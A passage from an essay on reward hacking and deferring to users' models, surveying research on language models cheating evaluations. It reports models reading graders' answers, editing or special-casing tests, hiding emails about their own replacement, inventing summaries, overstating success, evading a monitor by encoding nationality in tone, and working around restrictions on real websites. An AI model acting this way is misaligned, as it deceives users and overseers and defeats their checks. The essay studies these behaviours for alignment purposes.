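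Hide-and-seek provides a partial example. The researchers added walls to stop the hiders running away forever, and the hiders later learned to put ramps out of the seekers' reach by pushing them through the walls at the corners. The two tricks weren't closely related, so the example shows that one repair may not be the last, but not that the next problem will resemble the one just fixed.

Arbital suggests instead letting the agent use only kinds of plan that people have actively approved. This also excludes good options that nobody has thought of, as Auster and Pavoni found for lists of permitted actions. In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties looks doomed, but doubts that sensible developers would build such a system. He sees the problem as a reason to avoid any agent that pursues an explicitly defined goal.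 The page's author replies that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced agents, whatever their design, will end up maximising something over a very wide range of options.

Armstrong has proposed that the agent learn from the penalties. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner tells it not to break white vases. After similar corrections for blue and red ones, the robot should infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Some generalisation is unavoidable, since even "don't break white vases" must apply in every room and in any light. Language models that can recognise a hack as unintended may need only a few corrections. Armstrong leaves open whether an agent could learn most of what people want in this way, and whether it might instead learn to manipulate the person correcting it.

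An agent can also draw more than one rule from the corrections. After three penalties for passing through the sterile store, the hospital robot might learn to stay out of the store, or to use only the main corridors. Both rules fit everything the user has said, but if the store later moves, only the first rule lets the robot use the tunnel.

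## When the agent knows the user did not mean it

So far, the hospital robot has not known whether its user minds about the sterile store. Suppose now that it knows the user does, having heard the user complain about porters who cut through the store. Its map correctly shows the open tunnel, and it has the scoring rule right. It takes the tunnel anyway, for 16 points. More information about the building or the user wouldn't change this, because the robot already has that information and the fault lies in what it is disposed to do with it.

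The agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners couldn't have known that it was gaming its reward, according to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. METR contrasts it with modern language models, which can describe what a user wants, explain why a shortcut would be unacceptable, and still take the shortcut.

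### Three explanations and a test

| Explanation | What is wrong | What would have prevented the tunnel run |
|---|---|---|
| Model mismatch | The user's beliefs about what is possible | Telling the user about the tunnel before they write the reward |
| Reward error | The score that the objective gives an outcome | A penalty of more than 6 points for entering the store |
| Disposition | What the agent does when it knows that the score and the user's intention conflict | An agent that puts the user's intention first |

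All three can apply to one case. The missing penalty for the store explains why the tunnel scores higher than corridor A, but not why a robot that knows about the objection follows the score. A robot with a different disposition would take corridor A under the same reward.

One test for this is to ask the agent whether the user would approve of the route. If the robot answers "yes" and takes the tunnel, it has misjudged the user, and a better model of the user might solve the problem. If it answers "I can't tell", it had a reason to flag the tunnel. If it answers "no" and takes the tunnel anyway, the problem is probably its disposition.

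If someone asks the question after the run, the agent may be considering the user's view for the first time. Asking during the task may change the plan by drawing attention to the objection. It is better to ask beforehand, or to ask another copy of the agent in a separate session with the same information about the user. Even then, the question describes the route and suggests that something may be wrong with it, so a "no" shows that the agent can recognise the objection, but not that it would have thought of it while working.

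Published cheating rates often don't separate disposition from misunderstanding. NIST, the US standards agency, doesn't try to work out whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution broke the implicit expectations of a task. This is reasonable for checking whether a test score is valid, but it means a high cheating rate isn't always evidence of a bad disposition.

### What o3 answered about its own plans

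METR tested o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, on tasks in programming and AI research. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program found that answer in the scoring system and returned it, and also disabled a step needed to measure the running time.

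o3 cheated in this way in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. In one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

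After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user intended, so those cases look more like misunderstandings. Because METR asked afterwards, the ten answers don't show that o3 had considered the user's intention when it made the plan.

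METR also tried stating the intention in advance. It added a sentence or two to the instructions for one task and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| What METR added to the instructions | Runs out of 20 in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
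| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

Each wording had only 20 runs, so differences of two or three could easily be due to chance. But o3 planned to cheat in most runs under every wording, which is hard to explain if the only problem was that nobody had told it to respect the designer's intention.

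People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, so they had a reason to cheat too. METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated in the way the models did. The same scoring rules applied to people and models, so flaws in the rules can't fully explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

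o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. METR's interpretation is that it learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the habit over. A reward error in training may therefore have caused the disposition. But the user who now gives o3 a task didn't write the training reward, and correcting their own instructions may not be enough. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as cheating because it looked like a habit from training, although there was no route to exploit.

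### Tasks that only a shortcut can pass

Another way to rule out misunderstanding is to state the intention so clearly that the agent can hardly miss it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with two existing sets of programming problems, SWE-bench, which contains real bugs from large software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained puzzles. Each problem has a description of what the program should do and tests that check whether it does.

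Zhong and colleagues changed the tests to contradict the description. In one version of each problem, a single test expects a wrong answer, for example that 7 is not a prime number. In another version, two tests require different answers to the same question. A program that follows the description will fail, so every pass is evidence of a shortcut. The researchers instructed the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong.

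GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how many times the test had run, or changed the meaning of "equal" so that any comparison would succeed.

The user had explicitly ruled out these routes in advance, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, though still possible. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified code that matched a wrong test by saying the code preserved "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading of the task.

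The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect than in METR's trial. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so GPT-5 may have cheated on these problems mainly because it was unclear which mattered more to the user. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and the cheating that remained is better evidence of a disposition to cheat.

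Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a phrase that would immediately end the task and pass it to a person. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Without this option, an agent that reported a bad test had to keep working and was repeatedly told that it had failed. The OpenAI models' tendency to cheat depended heavily on whether they had another way to finish.

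### Eight settings, with and without code

Programming tests might reveal only a habit that models picked up from programming exercises. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore built eight settings, five of which involve no coding:

- **Sales.** An agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale.
- **Customer service.** An agent has to give every customer a link for rating its work. The measure is how much more often it withholds the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one.
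- **Email.** An assistant decides which messages the user should read. One message suggests replacing the assistant. The measure is how much more often the assistant hides it than a similar message about replacing a different product.
- **Multiple choice.** In one setting, the instructions reveal that a particular wrong answer will score highly. In another, they offer a misaligned action with a high reward and an aligned one without it.
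- **Data entry.** An agent has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The program that checks the work looks only for an answer in the right format.
- **Programming.** Two settings, one with easy problems and one with hard ones, each include a test that expects a wrong answer.

The email and customer service settings look for evidence of a model's motives in its behavior rather than in what it says about them. If an assistant hides a message about its own replacement but not a similar message about another product, it is responding to something other than the user's interest in reading email.

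Every frontier model gamed the specification in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. But even Claude Sonnet 3.7 once found the empty file in the data-entry task, read the checking program, and invented a summary of an article it had never seen. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some settings may be ambiguous, but argue that this can't explain most of the results, because in most settings at least one model had a low rate of gaming.

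They also compared four pairs of models before and after training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In every pair, the trained version gamed more often than the earlier one, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. The smallest increase came from a pair whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of trained models. The increase outside programming suggests that training on mathematics and code can affect behaviour on quite different tasks, although some of the models also had broader training.

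Telling models not to use a specific exploit brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but helped less in programming.

### Does greater capability bring more gaming?

In Pan and colleagues' 2022 experiments, greater ability often lowered the true reward. Their agents had no separate model of what the designers wanted, and training pushed them towards whatever scored well. A language model, by contrast, can find a route and decline to use it. For language models, it is therefore useful to separate two quantities:

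- f is the share of tasks in which the agent finds an unintended route.
- u is the share of those tasks in which it uses the route.

The rate of gaming is f × u, where f is the share of tasks in which the model finds a route and u is the share of those routes it uses. Suppose an older model finds a route in 20% of tasks and uses half of the routes it finds, while a newer model finds a route in 80% of tasks and uses a quarter of them. The rate doubles from 10% to 20%, although the newer model is only half as likely to use a route it has found.

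Most experiments measure only the product of f and u. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but hiding them lowers f and does not necessarily change u. Agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easier problems, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

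In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five sets of tests. They called an attempt a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the test and that this affected its grade, or was meant to. Language models made the judgements. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 31 sampled attempts and disagreed on another eight. The models agreed with the reviewers on all 31.

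On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software, the rates were:

| Developer | Model | Share of passed tasks with a violation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

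The usual violation was looking up the finished repair in the project's version history. When Luo and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Fable 5, they found one task in which only the older model committed a violation and 25 in which only the newer one did. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the numbers were 1 and 70. The researchers conclude that the newer models were reaching routes the older ones had not. This suggests that f rose, but u may have risen too, because an older model might have noticed the version history and left it alone.

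The later fall is also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Claude Fable 5, which had cheated on most of the tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 no longer passed. But even among the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because they didn't ensure that every model had the same access to the version history and the internet. If a model couldn't reach the finished repair, we can't infer anything about u from its low rate.

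Other results also conflict. Rogero cites *SpecBench*, which found less cheating by more capable models, and an evaluation in which METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same tools. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users of earlier ones reported. It gave each model three attempts at each of 20 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the baseline. But Rogero also cites an audit by the software company Cursor, which judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful repairs on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving a known solution. Both results can be right if the model's behaviour depends heavily on the task.

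*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit them in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. Some flaws were easier to discover than others. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined frequent honest wins with little cheating, so models that are better at a task aren't necessarily more likely to cheat at it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models didn't do so more often. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter more than its capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases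 and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

The evidence that f increases with capability is fairly strong, since finding a route takes search and understanding. There is no similar trend for u. Comparisons before and after reinforcement learning suggest that training can raise u, but training also improves ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing exploits that take little skill, and in the multiple-choice settings the instructions name the exploit. Even so, some models had trouble with the data-entry task before training and lacked the ability to game it.

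### Unintended actions on real websites

Most of these results come from artificial tasks, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

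In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction, and a restriction usually means that somebody objects. But a model can do something Anthropic didn't intend because it misread the situation, because its instructions were incomplete, or because it knew about the objection and went ahead. We can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that Anthropic didn't intend the action.

Rogero also cites Transluce, an AI research organisation that analysed real programming sessions. Transluce found that coding agents often overstated their success or weakened the processes meant to check their work, and it rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

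### Does the stated knowledge guide the action?

When asked whether the user would approve, an agent may answer correctly but not use that knowledge when it acts. An answer of "no" therefore doesn't show that the agent chose the score over the user's intention.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, provide evidence for this objection. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated what the model believed about its situation from its internal activity, and what it valued from its choices. Then they calculated how much value it lost by acting inconsistently with its beliefs:

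R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the action the model took, T(s, a) is the state that action leads to from state s, and g is the value the model seems to place on that state. E averages over the states the model may believe it is in, and the first term is for the best available action a′. If R is zero, the model did what was best given its own beliefs and values. R averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after reasoning. These are rough estimates, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's choices among four directions after reasoning, when guessing would get 25%.

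In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way it had chosen to go. This doesn't show that it preferred walking into walls. Similarly, a model might recognise that a user would object to a shortcut without that knowledge affecting what it does.

In at least one model, the response to failure may also affect whether the model cheats, whatever it knows about the user. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories with no cheating in them to identify a pattern of internal activity that represents a task going badly. In three language models, the pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated. Weakening it moderately made one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but weakening it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was no stronger before cheating than before honest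 failure.

One reply is that the fault is still in the agent. If a robot has a record of the user's objection and never consults it when choosing a route, informing the user better wouldn't solve the problem. The right repair does depend on whether the agent consults what it knows. If it doesn't, it may need only a check before it acts, but if it does and follows the score anyway, it needs different training.

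AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took the action. But models often didn't mention the issue in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of the other answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

A more direct reply is to change what a model believes and see whether its actions change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of o3 saved at different points in its training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. They then gave each copy a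 programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly followed the grader, even when it believed the leadership wanted the opposite. It often acknowledged this choice in its reasoning. The model's beliefs about the grader had a large effect on what it did, so a general failure to use knowledge wouldn't produce this pattern.

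Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model was trained to please. But the versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate.

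The same method could test the hospital robot. Two copies would have the same scoring rule, but one would learn that the user objects to deliveries through the store and the other that the user doesn't mind. If the first takes corridor A and the second takes the tunnel, knowledge of the user's intention guides the robot's actions. If both take the tunnel, that knowledge doesn't guide their actions, even if both correctly answer questions about what the user wants.

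## Deferring to the user's model

A deferring robot never has to choose between the score and the user's intention, because it considers only plans that make sense in the user's model. It stays out of the tunnel even if it doesn't know how the user feels about the sterile store.

### Beliefs, wishes and orders

Deferring to the user's beliefs is different from obeying their wishes or orders. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, separate what a person wants an agent to do from what they expect it to do, and an agent can respect one without the other. If the hospital user would like to save six minutes, a robot that takes the tunnel follows this wish but rejects the user's belief that the tunnel is sealed. Now suppose the user orders the robot to take corridor B, to keep corridor A free for a patient on a trolley. If the robot takes corridor A because it is quicker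 on the user's map, it disobeys the user while accepting everything they believe about the building.

It can be hard to tell a wish from an expectation. In an example from the same paper, a robot doesn't vacuum while the elderly people it lives with are asleep. They may not want it to, or they may not expect anyone to design a robot that vacuums at odd hours. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the distinction might not matter to the planning algorithm, but it does matter when the agent finds a new route. Learning that the tunnel is open changes a user's expectation that was based on the tunnel being sealed, but not a wish to keep robots out of the store.

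An agent defers, then, if its plan works in its own model and the user would regard the plan as one the agent might sensibly choose. The second condition covers norms as well as facts. Suppose a user knows that the tunnel is open and is the quickest route, but assumes that no robot would carry medicine that way because it passes through a sterile store. A robot that copied only the user's map would take the tunnel, even though the user would not expect it to.

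### Explicable planning

Planning researchers call a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, set two conditions for a plan π:

1. π reaches the goal in Mᴿ, the robot's model.
2. C(π, Mᴿₕ) ≈ C*(Mᴿₕ), where Mᴿₕ is the model the user thinks the robot has.

C(π, M) is the plan's cost in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. If cost is measured in minutes, the tunnel's cost is 4 in the hospital robot's model and infinite in the user's. Corridor A takes 10 minutes in both models, so it meets both conditions. Corridor B takes 14 minutes in both and qualifies only if "≈" allows four extra minutes.

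Their main example is a Mars rover. A software update lets it carry all its rock and soil samples at once, so it no longer has to empty its store between them. A Martian watching from a cave has learned an older and extremely cautious model of the rover. The Martian thinks that the rover must send back soil and rock data from a location before it can take a picture there. Once the rover is in position, it needs one action, which is to take the picture. The Martian expects six:

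1. Collect a soil sample.
2. Send the soil data.
3. Drop the sample.
4. Collect a rock sample.
5. Send the rock data.
6. Take the picture.

The one-action plan meets only the first condition, because in the Martian's model the camera can't be used yet. The six-action plan meets both. A rover that defers to the Martian's model therefore takes five unnecessary actions to get one photograph. It could instead explain up to six differences between the models, and the same paper studies how to balance explanations against extra actions.

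A looser version appears in Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*. The robot takes the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in both models, even if the user would think it a poor one. Sreedharan and colleagues use a weighted sum in their book on human-aware planning, in which the robot minimises

C(π, Mᴿ) + w · D(π)

D(π) is the plan's distance from the one the user expects, and w sets how much that distance matters. Suppose the distance is 0 for corridor A and 1 for any route the user doesn't expect. With w = 7, the tunnel's total is 4 + 7 = 11 and corridor A's is only 10, so the robot stays out of the tunnel. But it would take an unexpected two-minute route, whose total is 2 + 7 = 9. Like a penalty of 7 points for entering the store, the weighted version discourages surprising the user but allows it when the route is good enough.

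The robot also needs to know what the user expects. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) took an early approach that attaches task labels to the robot's actions and uses the labels to score each plan from 0 to 1. *Explicability?* objects that people can often name the purpose of an action they would never have predicted. A hospital user who saw the robot enter the tunnel could easily label the action "delivering medicine".

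### Training an agent on steps an overseer understands

Explicable planning happens when the agent chooses a plan. A training method can have a similar aim, to keep the agent from ever learning the unforeseen plan. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, for agents that might find strategies too complicated for people to evaluate.

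Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action a that maximises its reward now plus all the reward it can expect later:

r(s, a) + γr(s′, a′) + γ²r(s″, a″) + …

If the hospital robot tries the tunnel in training and reaches the ward, the 20 points for the delivery also raise the value of the turn into the tunnel four minutes earlier. This is how an agent can learn a plan that nobody foresaw. MONA removes the later terms and replaces them with an overseer's judgement:

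rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. An overseer who believes that the tunnel is sealed will give a low rᴬ for turning into it. The robot learns to take corridor A, although the overseer hasn't noticed anything wrong with the tunnel and may never have thought about the store.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. Both used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

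- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
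- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone. It described an English teacher's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh teacher with identical figures. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.
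- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, a robot earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the robot to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

The researchers built these small settings to contain a tempting plan. In the programming task, they also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

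The overseer has to judge a step before seeing what it leads to. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of a model made after reading the rewritten application. The trick returned because the rewritten text could still influence the frozen model's decision. Similarly, a hospital overseer who judged turns after seeing how quickly the medicine arrived would end up approving the tunnel.

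MONA is less strict than explicable planning in one respect, because it is easier to recognise a good plan than to think of one. Suppose the new route uses three lifts that the user knows about but has never thought of combining. An overseer might see at each lift why the next move helps, and approve it. The overseer could not judge the tunnel this way, because their information about it is wrong.

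Later work shows how much depends on the quality of the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data released for the box-pushing task. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent, whose approval came from a perfect source, never did, and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect source with simple learned models of approval. The best of these agents never exploited the camera either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its lack of exploitation is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely does the task as intended has little chance to exploit anything. The new runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most of them only once.

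MONA takes away one incentive to learn multi-step exploits. It doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as a program that looks up the expected answers to its tests, or remove a disposition that the agent acquired elsewhere. An agent can also still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

Deferring to the user's model also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues think that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised even experts. They advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems because they thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

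### What deferring protects

Deferring lets people rely on their expectations of the agent. A nurse who expects the robot to come along corridor A can wait there, and a porter can keep a trolley out of its way. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) warns that a robot whose behaviour makes no sense to the people around it adds to their mental load, which can reduce productivity, safety and trust.

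An expected plan isn't always a predictable one, though. If two corridors each took ten minutes, either would make sense to the user, but they couldn't tell which one the robot would take. Conversely, once the robot is halfway down the tunnel, anyone can predict where it will come out, even if the route is strange. *Explicability?* also raises the possibility that people will need expected behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks.

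Deferring to the user's model also protects against the agent's own mistakes. The controller that learned to play Doom inside a model of the game found a trick that worked only in the model. A robot may be similarly wrong about the tunnel. If each of the two maps shows a blocked route as open one time in ten, and the errors are independent, both will show the same blocked route as open only one time in a hundred, so a plan that works on both is much safer. The benefit is smaller if both maps came from the same out-of-date floor plan.

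An agent that defers to the user's model also avoids options the model implicitly excludes, without needing to know why they are excluded. It can therefore avoid harms that neither it nor the user has considered.

### What deferring costs

The most obvious drawback of deferring is that the user loses the benefit of the better route, and this can last indefinitely. Each time the robot takes corridor A and arrives in ten minutes, the user sees what they expected and has no reason to check the tunnel.

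More seriously, the user's beliefs may be dangerous to follow. The Martian's mistake makes the rover too careful, but a user's mistake can just as easily make a robot not careful enough. Suppose a chemical has spilled in corridor A and the user doesn't know. The robot can still get through, so corridor A meets both conditions for an explicable plan, and a deferring robot will carry the chemical onto the ward on its wheels.

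*Safe Explicable Planning* (2023) addresses this by adding a safety bound. The agent looks for the behaviour that best matches the user's expectations within that bound. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (2025) continues this work and notes that users may misunderstand the objective as well as the consequences of actions. For the spill, the robot would have to check the bound against its own model, because the user's model doesn't include the danger. The approach therefore gives up some deference, and somebody has to decide in advance which of the agent's beliefs can override the user's.

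Sometimes the user's plan can't be carried out. In the version of the rescue-robot example in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, the commander expects the robot to take a route whose last stretch is now blocked. The best open route goes through a passage that the commander wrongly believes is on fire. If the robot needs a plan that works in both models, it must clear a pile of rubble from a third passage, which takes a lot of effort. This plan isn't the best one in either model. The commander would wonder why the robot didn't take the expected route, and the robot would know that the passage the commander believes is on fire was easier.

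The hospital has the same problem if cleaners close corridor A. Corridor B still works in both models, but it isn't the best route in either. If the cleaners also close corridor B, no plan works in both models, and *Explicability?* concludes that the agent then has to communicate to reach a common understanding.

### When inference beats obedience

An agent could avoid some of these costs by working out what the user wants and acting on that. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare this with following orders. In their model, a human orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. Both want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to infer it from the orders, and the human sometimes gives a bad one. The probability of ordering action a is proportional to

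exp(Q(s, a; θ) / β)

Q is the value of the action, θ contains the weights the human puts on its features, and β measures how erratic the human is. (This β runs the opposite way from the one in inverse reward design, where a higher value meant a better designer.) The robot's *autonomy advantage*, Δ, is how much more reward it earns on average than it would by following every order:

Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, human's order)]

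A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which makes the best use of past orders never does worse than this on average, and does better unless the human always gives the best order. It does better because evidence from many orders lets it recognise a mistaken one. The more erratic the human, the more the robot can eventually gain, though it learns more slowly because each order provides less information.

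The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when the robot is wrong about which features the human cares about. When its model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it should have, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When its model was missing relevant features, it obeyed too rarely and could do worse than if it had always followed orders.

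The hospital example shows why a missing feature is so damaging. Suppose the user cares about the sterile store and orders corridor A, but the robot's model of the user contains only one feature, the length of the trip. The tunnel takes 4 minutes, corridor A takes 10 and corridor B takes 14. The tunnel is best for a user who likes short trips and corridor B for one who likes long trips, so corridor A is never the single best choice. The robot therefore treats every order to take corridor A as a mistake, and if it infers that the user is in a hurry, it takes the tunnel. Adding a feature for entering the store solves the problem, because corridor A is then the best choice for someone who wants to be quick and avoid the store.

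Milli and colleagues propose a test that would catch this. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have followed each order if it had no other evidence. A robot that uses the weights best fitting the evidence should nearly always follow a single order, since almost any order is the best choice under some set of weights. If the robot would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. The hospital robot would fail the test on every trip and go on taking corridor A. In the simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

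But the human in this model makes random errors, which tend to cancel out over many orders, whereas a false belief produces the same error every time. A user who thinks the tunnel is sealed will order corridor A on every trip, even if they would prefer the tunnel. If the robot's model of the user's preferences includes a feature for the store, and the robot assumes the user knows the tunnel is open, it will become more and more confident that the user wants to avoid the store. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't fit their model of error. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

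### The hospital robot with two users

Suppose one user would be happy for the robot to use the tunnel, and another would deduct 7 points for entering the sterile store. Both believe the tunnel is sealed, and they give the robot the same instructions.

| User | Value of corridor A | Value of the tunnel | Effect of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would welcome the tunnel | 10 | 16 | Loses 6 points a trip |
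| Would deduct 7 points for the store | 10 | 9 | Saves 1 point a trip |

The deferring robot takes corridor A for both. If the user objects to the tunnel with probability p and would deduct H points, deferring scores better on average than always taking the tunnel when pH is greater than 6. For an objection worth 7 points, the probability would have to be at least 86%, but for one worth 1,000, anything above 0.6% is enough.

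The second user is protected only while they mistakenly believe the tunnel is closed. Suppose a colleague tells them that it is open, without mentioning the store, and the robot learns of the conversation. The tunnel is now the quickest route in both models, so a robot that defers to the user's model will take it and go through the store.

The first user has the opposite problem. They lose 6,000 points over a thousand deliveries, although the robot could have mentioned the tunnel during the first one.

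## Telling the user about the new route

A robot that makes the same delivery every day can mention the tunnel without waiting for an answer. On the first trip it takes corridor A and sends a message saying that the tunnel is open, would save six minutes and passes through the sterile store. From the second trip onwards, it does what the user says. Over a thousand deliveries, the scores for the two users are:

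| What the robot does | User who would welcome the tunnel | User who would deduct 7 points for the store |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes corridor A | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Takes corridor A once, then follows the user's answer | 15,994 | 10,000 |
| Always takes the tunnel | 16,000 | 9,000 |

With one message, the first user gets nearly all the benefit of the tunnel, and the second loses only the time it takes to read it. Flagging the tunnel is worth less for a single urgent delivery, because the robot has to wait for the answer. The sums also hold only if the user understands what they are agreeing to, which depends on what the robot puts in the message.

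### The smallest set of corrections

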